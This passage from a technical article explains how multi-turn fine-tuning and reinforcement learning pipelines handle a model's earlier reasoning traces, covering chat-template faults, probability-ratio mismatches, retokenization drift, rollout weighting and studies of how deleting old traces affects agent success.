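|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 6.24 | 4.55 | 6.55 | 9 GB and 12 GB |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.52 | 3.56 | 5.48 | 14 GB and 18.8 GB |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.30 | 1.08 | 1.58 | 34 GB and 44 GB |

Duplication was 44 to 54 percent faster than unrolling when both used the same attention software. But duplication requires a custom mask, which the faster FlashAttention 2 does not support, and most developers would use FlashAttention 2 for unrolled examples. Compared with unrolling with FlashAttention 2, duplication was 5 percent faster for the 4B model and 21 to 22 percent faster for the two larger models, but it used about a third more memory.

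Packing affected speed more than duplication did. Packing alone sped up the unrolled FlashAttention runs by a factor of 2 to 3, and without it duplication was slower than unrolling for the 8B and 32B models. Duplication also did better on longer conversations. On the 8B model, it was 7 percent slower than unrolling for conversations of up to 5 turns but 23 percent faster for those of 8 to 16 turns. The token formula is consistent with this, since a two-turn version of the example chat has 2,200 tokens when unrolled and 2,300 when duplicated.

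A developer short of memory can split the conversation into a few chunks and duplicate only the replies in the current chunk. Using two chunks kept most of the speed gain, but memory use fell noticeably only for the 8B and 32B models. With six chunks, training was slower than plain unrolling.

According to the paper's abstract, the method preserves accuracy. The experiments measure only speed and memory, so the accuracy claim depends on the proof and on an implementation that follows it. The proof applies to the sum of the losses, but many trainers average the loss over a batch. Unrolled examples from one conversation can end up in different batches, where averaging gives their tokens slightly different weights. For a team with short conversations and a working pipeline, unrolling with packing is probably the better choice.

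### Keeping every trace in one example

When the deployed model will keep its old traces, the conversation can usually stay in one piece. The condition is that the rendering is prefix-stable, so that each target has the same tokens before it as it would in use. (Prefix stability also reduces computation in multi-turn reinforcement learning, as Thinking Machines' *Sequence Extension* explains.)

GLM 5.1's rendering is not prefix-stable, so Fireworks AI unrolls its conversations even in preservation mode. Each example then repeats all the earlier traces and replies. For the 20-turn chat, that comes to 210,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for GLM 5.2.

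A single dataset can mix examples that keep earlier reasoning with examples that remove it. For DeepSeek V4, Fireworks AI preserves reasoning traces in rows that declare tools, and strips them from the other rows and unrolls those rows. This matches how the model works in use only if the developer included the tool declarations in the training data. For most models with a choice of mode, Fireworks AI advises setting the mode explicitly, because leaving it empty loads an older renderer that doesn't fully match the documented behaviour.

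Turning on `assistant_only_loss` in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, can change how TRL treats old reasoning traces. The option limits the loss to the assistant's messages, which it finds through markers in the chat template. Most templates lack these markers, so TRL automatically replaces the template for known families such as Qwen3, according to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* says that the Qwen3 replacement also writes the think block in every assistant message. It does so because TRL uses the same file for reinforcement learning with tools, which needs a prefix-stable template.

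For a Qwen3 model and the 20-turn chat, the result depends on the settings as follows.

| TRL setup | Rendered tokens | Earlier traces | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, default settings | 4,800 | Deleted | All tokens, including the user's |
| Whole conversation, `assistant_only_loss=True` | 20,000 | Kept | All traces and replies |
| One prompt and completion per user turn, default settings | 58,000 | Deleted | The current trace and reply |

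Only the setup in the bottom row trains Qwen3 on the histories its own template produces in a plain chat. The middle row suits deployments that keep old reasoning traces, which the standard Qwen3 template removes.

### Faults in the training data

**Deleted targets.** A template written for deployment will also delete old reasoning traces from training data, without warning. In the top row of the table above, this removes 15,200 tokens. The loss curve won't show the deletion, because missing tokens have no loss, but the number of target tokens will. With loss on the assistant's messages only, the example chat should have 19,000 target tokens, but it has 3,800 after the deletion.

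The 19 turns that had their reasoning removed may still be training targets, in which case the model practises answering without reasoning. XTuner prevents this by default because it trains only on the last message. Setting `only_last_assistant_loss=False` makes it train on every reply. The XTuner page describes both this setting and the deletion of earlier traces, but has no warning that together they train the model on replies without their reasoning.

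In the extreme case, no target has a trace. The cloud company Crusoe fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on a customer-support classification dataset that contained only answers, and afterwards the model's think blocks were always empty. Crusoe's *Preserving the trace* explains that the template always writes an opening think tag, so every target began with an empty think block, and the model learned to write one. Crusoe ran this experiment itself, on a single-turn task. Training on a dataset in which one reply in twenty still has its trace may do less damage, but it also pushes the model toward empty think blocks.

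Developers can fix this by keeping such replies as history and excluding them from the loss. If the model should also be able to answer without thinking, they can train on the reply but exclude the empty think block before it. A model card on FriendliAI describes doing this for Qwen3.6 with the final reply in 390 rows of ordinary chat data. The software inserts the empty block when a user turns thinking off, so the model needs to respond to it but not write it.

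TRL's replacement template for Qwen3 writes a think block even for a message with no reasoning. If a developer removes the old traces from the data and then turns on `assistant_only_loss`, the history will contain empty think blocks that the standard template would not add. These blocks also become training targets unless the developer limits the loss to the last turn.

An empty think block is sometimes correct, as with the official Qwen 3.6 template in preservation mode. In other cases it appears because the reasoning was stored in the wrong field. According to *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a community project on Hugging Face, the official Qwen 3.8 template no longer checks the message text for reasoning. A conversation that stores it there gets an empty think block followed by the real one. An empty block alone doesn't show whether there is an error, so the developer should render the same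 messages with the deployment template and compare the results.

Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* shows that the standard Qwen3 template puts an empty think block before a tool call without reasoning when that call is the last message. The template omits the block once the tool result follows. TRL's `is_chat_template_prefix_preserving` function tests a template for such changes.

Many multi-turn datasets include a reasoning trace only for the final turn, or none at all. A developer can train on such data with the setting that preserves earlier traces and not notice that the model never receives an earlier trace as input. A quick test is to render the data once with earlier traces kept and once with them removed. If the two versions differ only in empty think blocks, the data had no earlier traces.

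Full traces from closed models are rarely available, so some developers generate substitutes. Goru and colleagues could not find a public multi-turn dataset with reasoning in every turn, so they had gpt-4.1-mini write a trace for each reply in an existing dataset. They gave the model the conversation so far and the finished reply, and it wrote reasoning that could have led to that reply. These traces were sufficient for measuring speed, but they have a weakness as training data, because reasoning written with the answer in view may skip the search and the mistakes that real reasoning contains.

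Real traces can also be unsuitable as training examples. A model that could read its earlier reasoning may write "as I worked out earlier" and continue from there. If the developer strips that earlier reasoning and trains on the later trace, the model learns to rely on work that isn't in its prompt. It is safest to collect traces with earlier reasoning kept or removed just as it will be in deployment.

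### Inspecting the rendered examples

All of these faults are visible in the tokens that reach the trainer, so the developer should inspect those tokens rather than the dataset file. Fireworks AI writes them to a file when `render_samples_file` is set. Its guide *Debug SFT tokenization* describes records that hold the token IDs and loss mask after the template has run, and suggests decoding the tokens with a local copy of the tokenizer. The file holds 20 examples by default, so a single unrolled 20-turn conversation would fill it.

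In TRL and many other trainers, a label of −100 marks a token without loss. This function prints an example as alternating stretches of context and target:

```python
from itertools import groupby

def show(token_ids, labels, tokenizer):
    pairs = zip(token_ids, labels)
    for is_target, run in groupby(pairs, key=lambda p: p[1] != -100):
        text = tokenizer.decode([token for token, _ in run])
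        print("TARGET " if is_target else "context", repr(text))
```

In a correct example, each target span starts with the reasoning, or with the think tag before it, and ends with the token that closes the message. If a target starts with the reply, its reasoning is missing. If the closing token is outside the target, the model won't learn to stop.

Reading the examples works for a few conversations. For a full check, the developer can reuse the nonsense words from the rendering test, putting one in every trace and another in every reply. The developer then renders one conversation of $N$ turns and counts how often the words from turn $i$ appear as target and as context across all the resulting examples.

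| Method | Trace word as target | Trace word as context | Reply word as target | Reply word as context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled, traces stripped | 1 | 0 | 1 | $N-i$ |
| Duplicated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preserved, one example | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Preserved and unrolled (GLM 5.1) | 1 | $N-i$ | 1 | $N-i$ |

If a word from a reasoning trace never appears in the training examples, the chat template has deleted a target. The loss is still being applied to the conversation history if a word in a reply is used as a target more than once.

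Goru and colleagues' proof provides a way to test whether duplication works, which counting words can't do because the text doesn't show the attention mask. The developer runs one conversation through the same model twice, once unrolled and once duplicated, with dropout turned off, and adds up the loss over all target tokens each time. The two sums should agree apart from rounding. If the duplicated version has a much lower loss on the replies, the output copy can probably attend to the context copy and is reading the answer from it.

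## Running reinforcement learning over many turns

In supervised fine-tuning, the conversations are finished before training starts, so a developer can render them and inspect the result. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates the training data during training. Software renders the history again before every step, and the trainer later has to reconstruct the context the model had when it generated each token.

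A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, with all its steps and tool results. Its score is called the *reward*, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. In GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward $r$ becomes an *advantage*:

$$A = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of four attempts succeed, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When Liu, Qian and colleagues trained small Qwen models to use tools, this happened with up to 80 percent of prompts (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, 2026).

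The *policy update* then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. In the simplest version, every token the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage, from the first reasoning trace to the final reply.

### One training example or many

With a prefix-stable rendering, each step only adds to the previous sequence, so a rollout of $T$ steps fits into one training example. If every step breaks the prefix, each step needs its own example, which repeats the history before it. According to Thinking Machines' documentation for its training service, Tinker, compute grows as $O(T)$ with prefix stability and $O(T^2)$ without it.

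For example, suppose each step of an agent's task adds a 600-token tool result, a 300-token trace and a 100-token tool call. Under preservation, 100 steps make one example of 100,000 tokens. Under full stripping, they make 100 examples, each containing the current step in full plus 700 tokens for every earlier step, for a total of about 3.6 million tokens. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the total under preservation and roughly quadruples it under full stripping.

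Thinking Machines suggests a compromise, which is to keep all traces for $N$ steps, delete them together, and then start accumulating again. Each deletion starts one new example. If a step has $k$ tokens in total and $v$ without its trace, the number of training tokens is

$$kT + \frac{vT(T-N)}{2N}$$

when $N$ divides $T$. The table applies this to the 100-step task.

| Treatment | Examples | Training tokens | Longest prompt |
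|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 1 | 100,000 | 99,600 |
| Removal every 10 steps | 10 | 415,000 | 72,600 |
| Full stripping | 100 | 3,565,000 | 69,900 |

Removing traces every ten steps shortens the longest prompt almost as much as full stripping, with less than an eighth of the training tokens. But for a fixed $N$, the number of training tokens still grows with the square of $T$, because tool calls and results keep accumulating. Only the old reasoning is bounded under this scheme, although Thinking Machines describes the context as bounded.

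Stripping earlier reasoning at user turns breaks the prefix only when a new user message arrives. It takes the same compute as preservation if the whole task follows from one request, and the same as the middle row if the 100 steps are split evenly across ten requests. The full quadratic growth in compute therefore applies mainly to long chats and to agents that strip at every step, including those that do so accidentally by labeling tool results as user messages.

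How much the extra tokens slow training depends on the workload. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the policy update took three to five times as much computation as rollout generation, so processing repeated history would slow training considerably. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training large agents, reports that generation takes most of the time in agentic RL. In that case, stripping earlier reasoning may slow training more through the loss of the prefix cache than through the extra tokens in the update. Miles sends all requests from one episode to the same server, and in a reference run it reused cached text for 96 percent of the prefix.

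*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) deletes the old traces and builds a separate training example for each round. According to the paper, if the whole rollout stays in one sequence and an attention mask hides the old traces, the hidden tokens still take up positions, so the visible ones are farther apart in training than they were during the rollout. Assigning the positions by hand, as in Goru and colleagues' duplication method, would also correct the distances.

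### Sampling under one history and updating under another

The most serious error is to generate a rollout with one history and compute the update with another. A developer might sample with a template that strips earlier reasoning traces, then put the complete conversation, traces included, into one training example to save compute. Or an agent might keep its traces during the rollout, but the trainer renders the finished message list with a template that deletes them.

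Many RL algorithms compare the probability of each sampled token $y$ in the trainer with its probability when the model wrote it:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(y \mid \text{history in the trainer})}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(y \mid \text{history in the rollout})}$$

This ratio is meant to correct for weight changes since the rollout. With a clip range of 0.2, the update maximises the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\text{clip}(\rho, 0.8, 1.2)\,A$, where clip limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. When the limit makes the second expression smaller, the token contributes nothing to the update, because changing its probability no longer affects the objective.

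Suppose a token had a probability of 0.6 during the rollout and has 0.3 after the trainer renders the history differently. The ratio is 0.5, although no weight has changed. If the advantage is +1, the two expressions are 0.5 and 0.8. The unclipped one is smaller, so the update still raises the token's probability, but the gradient on its log-probability is half as large as it should be. If the advantage is −1, the expressions are −0.5 and −0.8. The clipped one is smaller, so the token gets no update.

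| Probability in the rollout | Probability in the trainer | Ratio | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Full push up | Full push down |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Half push up | No push |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | No push | Double push down |

The update therefore treats successes and failures differently for reasons unrelated to what the model did. Real differences can be much larger than this. In the earlier number game, a model that can read its old trace gives "82" a probability close to 1. Without the trace, the probability might be about 1 in 99, which would make the ratio about 0.01. Any update that still takes effect also changes the token's probability given the wrong history.

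*Algorithms*, a documentation page for Prime Intellect's open-source trainer prime-rl, describes an alternative to clipping. The trainer's default loss drops a token's advantage term if the token's probability has changed by more than 0.1 in either direction. It would drop the term for the token in the example whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Training might then look stable while many tokens contribute nothing to learning, so developers should track how many tokens the trainer drops or clips.

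The fault shows up in the ratio only if the denominator comes from the rollout. Some trainers compute the old probability from the same re-rendered history they use for the new one. The ratio in the example is then 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, and the token gets a full update under the wrong history without any warning. A simple test is to save the sampler's probabilities and compare them with the trainer's before any weights change. They should agree closely on every token, with slight differences because the two programs use different numerical methods.

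As Prime Intellect explains, merging the steps can't fix the error. Let $A_1$ be the first reply as the model wrote it and $A_1'$ the changed version in the next prompt. If the merged example contains $A_1'$, the probabilities for the first reply are wrong because the model never wrote that version. If it contains $A_1$, the probabilities for the second reply are wrong because the model had read $A_1'$ before writing it. When prime-rl finds such a mismatch, it starts a new example with the prompt the model received.

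Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) goes further and argues that the objective is undefined once an agent rewrites its history. It recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as a prompt and training only on what comes after. In a chat that strips earlier reasoning at each user turn, this means training on the last turn only. The argument holds for a single merged sequence, but not when each output has its own training example, because each token then has a well-defined probability under the prompt it came from. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that training must preserve the prompt under which the model sampled each action.

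### When the same text becomes different tokens

The token history can change even if the developer keeps every reasoning trace, because most vocabularies allow several token sequences for the same text. In an example from He and colleagues, a model writes "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving". The agent receives this as ordinary text and sends it back with the next request, where the tokenizer splits it into "hav" and "ing". The trainer would then be computing probabilities for tokens the model didn't choose.

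Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often decoding and re-encoding a rollout changes its tokens. They tested four models on arithmetic and word problems. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on word problems, 4 to 5 percent of rollouts changed. In all other cases, at most 0.39 percent did. In the worst case, 0.08 percent of the sampled tokens changed.

Dong and Qin deliberately split some tokens in two to test how sensitive training is to such changes. Splitting about one token in 25 shifted a single update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch with different rollouts did. They also trained 18 pairs of models on word problems, one model in each pair on the original tokens and the other with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the original tokens did better in 14 pairs. Its average advantage over all 18 was 1.6 percentage points,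 with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

For pure changes in tokenization, Dong and Qin's results don't support Hugging Face's claim that re-encoding makes the gradient signal "completely unreliable". Such changes affected far fewer tokens in their audit than in their training test. Other kinds of re-encoding do more harm because they also change the text. When Dong and Qin reapplied a chat template to six constructed conversations, the text stayed the same in only two. When they rebuilt nine tool calls from their parsed form, the text changed every time. Deleting an 800-token reasoning trace is an even larger change, so a developer with limited time should check for missing traces before looking for words split into different tokens.

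A single changed token still breaks the prefix, however, so the trainer has to start another example. The remedy is to keep the model's original tokens:

1. **Store the token IDs.** The pipeline saves the exact prompt and output tokens of every request, along with the sampler's probabilities. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option in that inference engine, `return_token_ids`, which returns them through an OpenAI-compatible interface.
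2. **Tokenise only what is new.** When a tool result arrives, the pipeline tokenises that message and appends it to the stored sequence. It parses the model's output to find the tool call, but never turns the parsed text back into tokens. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that works this way.
3. **Compare with a full render.** The pipeline renders the complete conversation with the official template and reports any difference from the stored version.

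For the second step, the pipeline needs the tokens that the template puts around a new message. In *Agentic RL*, Hugging Face renders a dummy conversation with and without a tool result and takes the extra tokens at the end. This works only if adding the result leaves everything before it unchanged, which was true for 18 of the 19 model families Hugging Face tested. The exception was Qwen3, because of the empty think block described in the previous section.

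jybsuper, in *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization*, describes the harder case of adding the model's own messages in VeRL, an open-source RL library. VeRL first tokenised each message separately, with handwritten rules for the markers around it. But two newlines that form one token in a full render became two tokens at a boundary between pieces. The next version rendered the conversation with and without its latest message and used the difference. This failed on QwQ-32B and Qwen3, whose templates delete an old trace when a new user message arrives, so the shorter render was no longer a prefix of the longer one.

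VeRL's final version always starts from the same short conversation, with one system message and one user message, and adds only the message being tokenised. An assistant message is therefore always last when VeRL tokenises it, so its trace stays in. At the end of each rollout, VeRL compares the assembled tokens with a full render and warns about differences. If the template strips traces, a multi-turn chat will always differ where the full render omits the earlier ones, so the developer needs to check for differences elsewhere.

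*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter check. After every step, the training system renders the history with the production template, inserting the model's raw output unchanged. It stops if the rendered text doesn't match the stored rollout. This catches small errors in the surrounding text, such as a missing newline, as soon as they occur.

A pipeline that stores the original tokens must still choose which reasoning traces the model sees. If it only appends to the token sequence, it keeps every trace. The resulting context is the same as if traces were stripped at each new user message, until the second user message arrives. If earlier traces will be stripped when the model is deployed, the pipeline should render a new prompt at each user message, sample from that prompt, and store it as the start of a new training example.

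Some systems restore the original tokens too late. According to He and colleagues, the AReaL and verl Uni-Agent frameworks replace re-encoded text in a new prompt with the tokens they stored earlier. If the model generated its next output from the re-encoded text, this replacement makes the sequence continuous but reintroduces the mismatch between the tokens used in generation and those used in training. The stored tokens need to be in the prompt before generation starts.

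### Weighting the examples from one rollout

Removing earlier reasoning traces splits one rollout into several training examples, which can change how much weight each rollout gets. Broken prefixes, subagents and summaries have the same effect. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B as a coding agent, only 36 percent of rollouts remained a single example, and the average rollout became 2.4 examples.

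Suppose a successful rollout with reward 1 is split into three examples and a failed one with reward 0 stays whole. The average reward is 0.5 over the two rollouts but 0.75 over the four examples. Before division by the standard deviation, using the average over examples reduces the advantage of the successful rollout from 0.5 to 0.25 and changes that of the failed one from −0.5 to −0.75, even though the model did nothing differently. He and colleagues therefore calculate advantages over whole rollouts.

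The loss has a similar problem. If the trainer averages over examples, a rollout split into three pieces has three times the weight of an unsplit one. He and colleagues instead average over the tokens in each rollout, then over the rollouts. In their coding experiment, validation reward reached 35.0 percent with advantages calculated over examples and 33.1 percent with advantages calculated over rollouts. Adding the new loss average to the rollout-level advantages raised it to 38.2 percent. The test split has about 400 tasks, so the gain over the 35.0 percent setting is around 13 tasks. These appear to be single runs, which makes the ranking uncertain, but the argument for counting each rollout once doesn't depend on the ranking.

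All the examples from one rollout should also go into the same policy update. Otherwise the trainer evaluates the rollout's early and late steps under different versions of the model, because the weights change with each update.

### How later rewards reach an earlier trace

RL can reward a reasoning trace for contributing to the next action. It may also reward the trace for contributing to later steps, depending on whether the trace is still in the model's context at those steps.

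Consider the first step of a task, with trace $t_1$ and visible action $a_1$. Under full stripping, all later prompts contain $a_1$ but not $t_1$. If the final reward $R$ doesn't depend on the trace directly, then for a given starting prompt

$$P(R \mid t_1, a_1) = P(R \mid a_1)$$

When a model's earlier reasoning is removed, two traces that lead to the same action have the same chance of success afterwards. Keeping the reasoning can make their chances differ, because the model may do better at a later step after reading one trace than the other.

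An earlier section described an agent looking for a bug. Suppose one trace lists three possible causes and ends by testing the first, while another mentions only the first and ends with the same test. Suppose also that under full stripping, the agent fixes the bug half the time with either trace. Under preservation, the list might help when the first test finds nothing, and raise the success rate to 60 percent. Over many rollouts, the traces with lists would then have higher advantages, so training would make such lists more common and teach the model to write its traces as notes for later steps.

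This is an inference from how the objective works, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. Under stripping, each trace still gets its rollout's advantage, so training may sometimes reinforce writing a list because later steps happened to go well, even though those steps couldn't see the list. Those updates should cancel out on average. The model could still learn to keep notes, but only in a file or a visible reply. Stripping at user turns is an intermediate case, since a trace can serve as a note until the next user message. The incentive to write notes for later steps could also affect how much a trace reveals to someone monitoring the model.

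Training must preserve earlier reasoning and also count the reward towards the step that produced it. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) trains a model to write, check and refine solutions over several rounds, with earlier output in view. Each round is rewarded only for its own result, because passing credit between rounds made training more sensitive to its settings, so an early output gets no credit for helping a later round. In *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, by contrast, every round shares the final reward. Hugging Face's method of training only on what follows the last rewrite gives earlier traces no credit.

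Sharing one reward equally across a rollout is crude, since it gives the same credit to a decisive insight and a wasted step. He and colleagues leave better credit assignment to future work.

### Moving a model from stripping to preservation

Qwen3's developers trained it with old traces removed, but Thinking Machines expects the model to adapt quickly to preserved traces during RL fine-tuning, though it gives no measurements. If the model does adapt quickly, developers could use the prefix-stable rendering, which takes less compute, without much concern for how the model was originally trained.

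There is some evidence that Qwen3 can use its earlier reasoning before any further training. Liu and colleagues found that keeping this reasoning raised the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, by about 3 to 5 percent, averaged over three random seeds. In a separate test, multi-turn scores varied by up to about 3 percent between seeds, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The Hangman results for the two Qwen3 models are clearer evidence, and earlier reasoning also helped Qwen3-8B in the longer file-lock episodes.

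These results suggest that the switch to keeping old reasoning traces doesn't badly disrupt Qwen3. They don't show how quickly RL would improve its use of those traces, or whether it would eventually match a model trained with them from the start. Other models may respond differently.

Experiments on training itself come close to the question but don't answer it. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with its full reasoning history, but did no matching run with the history stripped. *PACT* (2026) trains the same model with an expert's solution as extra context. Removing the expert's reasoning from the context used to compute the probability ratios lowered a task score from 33.21 to 26.12, about as much as removing the tool responses did (25.94). This suggests that reasoning in the context can matter for the update, but the reasoning came from an expert, not from the model's own earlier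 steps.

eewer's *Qwen3-4B-Thinking-Preservation*, on Hugging Face, combines the original Qwen3-4B weights with a template that keeps every reasoning trace. It is meant to make agent training match evaluation, but the page reports no results. As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained the same model with and without its earlier reasoning and compared the outcomes.

Such an experiment could start two runs from the same Qwen3 checkpoint, with the same tasks and rewards, one stripping old traces and the other preserving them. At regular intervals, the researchers would test both models with and without old traces. If Thinking Machines is right, the preserving run should do at least as well as the stripping run after only a few updates. If RL also teaches the model to write useful notes in its traces, deleting them should increasingly hurt the preserving run as training continues.

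The comparison would need many repetitions. Dong and Qin trained 16 pairs of models that differed only in the order of the training data, and the differences in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points. With that much variation, it would take about 31 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. A model larger than their half-billion-parameter one might vary less between runs, but each run would cost much more.

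## Checking that training and deployment show the model the same history

Different teams often maintain the trainer, the inference server and the client program, all of which handle a model's earlier reasoning. The model may therefore see one kind of history in training and another after release.

A model trained with its old traces in view may lose them in deployment. During training, it could write a plan in one trace and read it again twenty steps later, so it didn't need to write the plan anywhere else. Without the traces, it would probably repeat tool calls, forget constraints, contradict its own choices, or stop too soon because the remaining steps are no longer in the prompt. A test with one question and one tool call would probably not show these failures.

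Conversely, a model can train on stripped histories and then receive its old traces in deployment. No information is missing, so the symptoms should be milder. The model might copy old traces into new ones or carry over outdated conclusions. It may even benefit from the extra context. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, found that turning on earlier reasoning only at evaluation raised the score of a supervised fine-tuned model by 3.43 percentage points and that of an RL model trained without earlier reasoning by 2.27 points.

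*UI-Mate* also varies the training, which few experiments do. Also including earlier reasoning in supervised fine-tuning added about 2.85 points. In RL, however, the model became confident sooner and explored less when it could read its earlier reasoning. For this kind of agent, running RL on histories without earlier reasoning and deploying with full histories may work better than making the two match.

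*Agent World Model* (2026) tests mismatches between training and deployment directly, but it removes whole steps from the history rather than just reasoning traces. It compares Qwen3 agents trained with and without a limit that keeps only the most recent part of the history, testing each agent both with and without the limit. The agents did best when the limit applied in both training and testing. Because the limit also removes old tool results, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of losing old reasoning.

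### Deleting earlier reasoning from eight models

Li and colleagues measured how losing old reasoning traces affects deployed models. They gave eight open models the multi-turn tasks from BFCL, in which a user makes two to eight requests and the model calls functions in a simulated environment. In some tasks, a function or parameter the model needs is missing. Five models attempted all 794 tasks, and the other three attempted 200 of them.

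The researchers ran each model with three renderings of the history. One kept every trace, one removed the traces from all earlier user turns, and one removed only those from the first 40 percent of user turns. All three kept the traces from the current tool loop. The researchers used three random seeds for every combination, and the benchmark's official checker scored the results without access to information about which rendering the model had received.

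*Deletion sensitivity* is the success rate with earlier traces kept minus the success rate with them removed, in percentage points. A positive value means that deletion lowers the success rate.

| Model | All traces kept | Earlier turns' traces removed | First 40% removed | Deletion sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 14.7% | +51.3 (47.2 to 55.3) |
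| GLM-Z1-9B-0414 | 19.2% | 2.7% | 6.3% | +16.5 (13.1 to 20.1) |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 23.8% | +1.3 (−1.3 to 3.9) |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% | −0.1 (−4.3 to 4.1) |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 39.2% | −0.2 (−3.0 to 2.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | 36.2% | −0.5 (−3.2 to 2.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | 35.4% | −3.1 (−5.8 to −0.4) |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | 3.1% | −3.9 (−5.1 to −2.9) |

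Baichuan-M2-32B solved 309 of 596 tasks with its earlier reasoning traces and 3 of 573 without them. Removing the traces lowered the solve rate by 47 to 54 percentage points, depending on the seed. The drop was largest on ordinary tasks, at 64.7 points, and was only 7.8 points on tasks with a missing function.

The gain for R1-Distill-14B is small in absolute terms, because the model solved very few tasks under any rendering. It solved 17 of 1,852 with its traces kept and 92 of 1,892 with them removed. The study also excluded about a fifth of its sessions as invalid.

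Model size does not predict sensitivity. The three 32-billion-parameter models have sensitivities of −0.2, +1.3 and +51.3. In the GLM family, the smaller model lost much more than the larger one, but size made little difference among the Qwen3 models.

### Removing part of the history

Li and colleagues also deleted different amounts of old reasoning from Qwen3-32B on 200 tasks. Its success rate was 56.5 percent with nothing deleted, and 53.0, 54.5, 56.0 and 55.0 percent with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent deleted. Deleting a random half gave 55.0 percent. They argue that if the model used old traces as a store of results, its success rate would fall further as more was deleted. But deleting all the old reasoning barely lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate, so the test would be more informative on a model that needs its traces.

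For the two sensitive models, the only evidence of this kind comes from the rendering that removes traces from the first 40 percent of turns, rounded down. Baichuan-M2-32B lost 37.1 points with this rendering, compared with 51.3 with full deletion, and GLM-Z1-9B lost 12.9, compared with 16.5. Because of the rounding, a task with two user turns loses no traces, so the loss on longer tasks must be larger than these averages. The Baichuan figure should be treated with some caution because it is based on 632 valid sessions, while 200 tasks and three seeds allow at most 600.

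Partial deletion can also be worse than full deletion. GLM-Z1-32B solved 23.8 percent of tasks when it lost only its early traces and 27.8 percent when it lost all of them. If sessions are independent, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. This may be because a history is harder for the model to follow when only some replies include reasoning. A conversation that switches providers partway through can end up with this kind of history.

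### Looping, quiet failure and re-derivation

The recorded tool calls show three reactions to deletion. R1-Distill-14B often looped. With all traces kept, 16.8 percent of its sessions contained the same call at least twice. The share rose to 22.7 percent with all earlier traces removed and to 66.4 percent with only the early ones removed. In one session, the model listed the same directory 418 times.

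Baichuan-M2-32B tended to fail without producing an error. It solved one task in four calls with its reasoning traces, but without them it changed directory once and then stopped. The log of such a session looks like that of an easy task. Similarly, *UI-Mate* reports that earlier reasoning made its agents less likely to declare a task done too early.

Without its earlier reasoning traces, Qwen3-8B sometimes worked out its plan again. It completed one task in 6 calls with the traces and 410 without them, while another task took only one extra call. The success rate alone would not show these extra calls. Li and colleagues call this replanning "compensation", but the 410 calls could also have been a loop that happened to end in success.

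### Does a training mismatch explain the differences?

Baichuan-M2-32B may have learned to rely on earlier reasoning traces that it could read during training, or it may be bad at working out a plan again from the visible history. Li and colleagues cannot distinguish these explanations because they tested finished models that differ in their data, size and training methods, and did not train any model both with and without its old traces.

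The two GLM models don't fit the simplest version of the mismatch explanation. Their model cards, *GLM Z1 9B 0414* and *glm z1 32b 0414*, recommend keeping only the visible reply in the history, so deleting the traces produces the recommended history for both models. The 32B model did about equally well with and without its traces, as you might expect, but the 9B model's success fell from 19.2 to 2.7 percent without them. A model card describes intended use, not training, so the 9B model may have trained on a different kind of history.

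The "kept" prompts may not have contained the old reasoning, because the study passes every request through the model's official chat template. According to the GLM model cards, the template removes hidden reasoning from the history, and the original Qwen3 template removes old traces at each new user message. Li and colleagues don't explain how the traces got past these templates. If the Qwen3 template deleted them, the model received the same prompt in every condition, and its deletion sensitivity would be close to zero however much it could have used its old reasoning. That would also explain the flat dose test. The large loss for GLM-Z1-9B suggests that its prompts, at least, did differ. Searching the rendered prompts for a few words of old reasoning would show whether each model received it.

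### Two different results for Qwen3-8B

Liu and colleagues found a gain of about 3 to 5 points for Qwen3-8B, but the deletion study did not reproduce it. In that study, keeping old reasoning lowered the model's score by 0.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Both papers used the multi-turn part of BFCL and three seeds.

The two papers may not have removed the same traces. Li and colleagues always kept the reasoning from the current tool loop, while Liu and colleagues do not say whether they did. Their diagram does not show which they did, because it depicts a prompt just after a new user message, where full stripping and stripping at user turns look the same. If they also removed traces inside the tool loop, their effect should be larger. The template problem would also explain the difference, because it would make the two conditions identical for Qwen3-8B in the deletion study.

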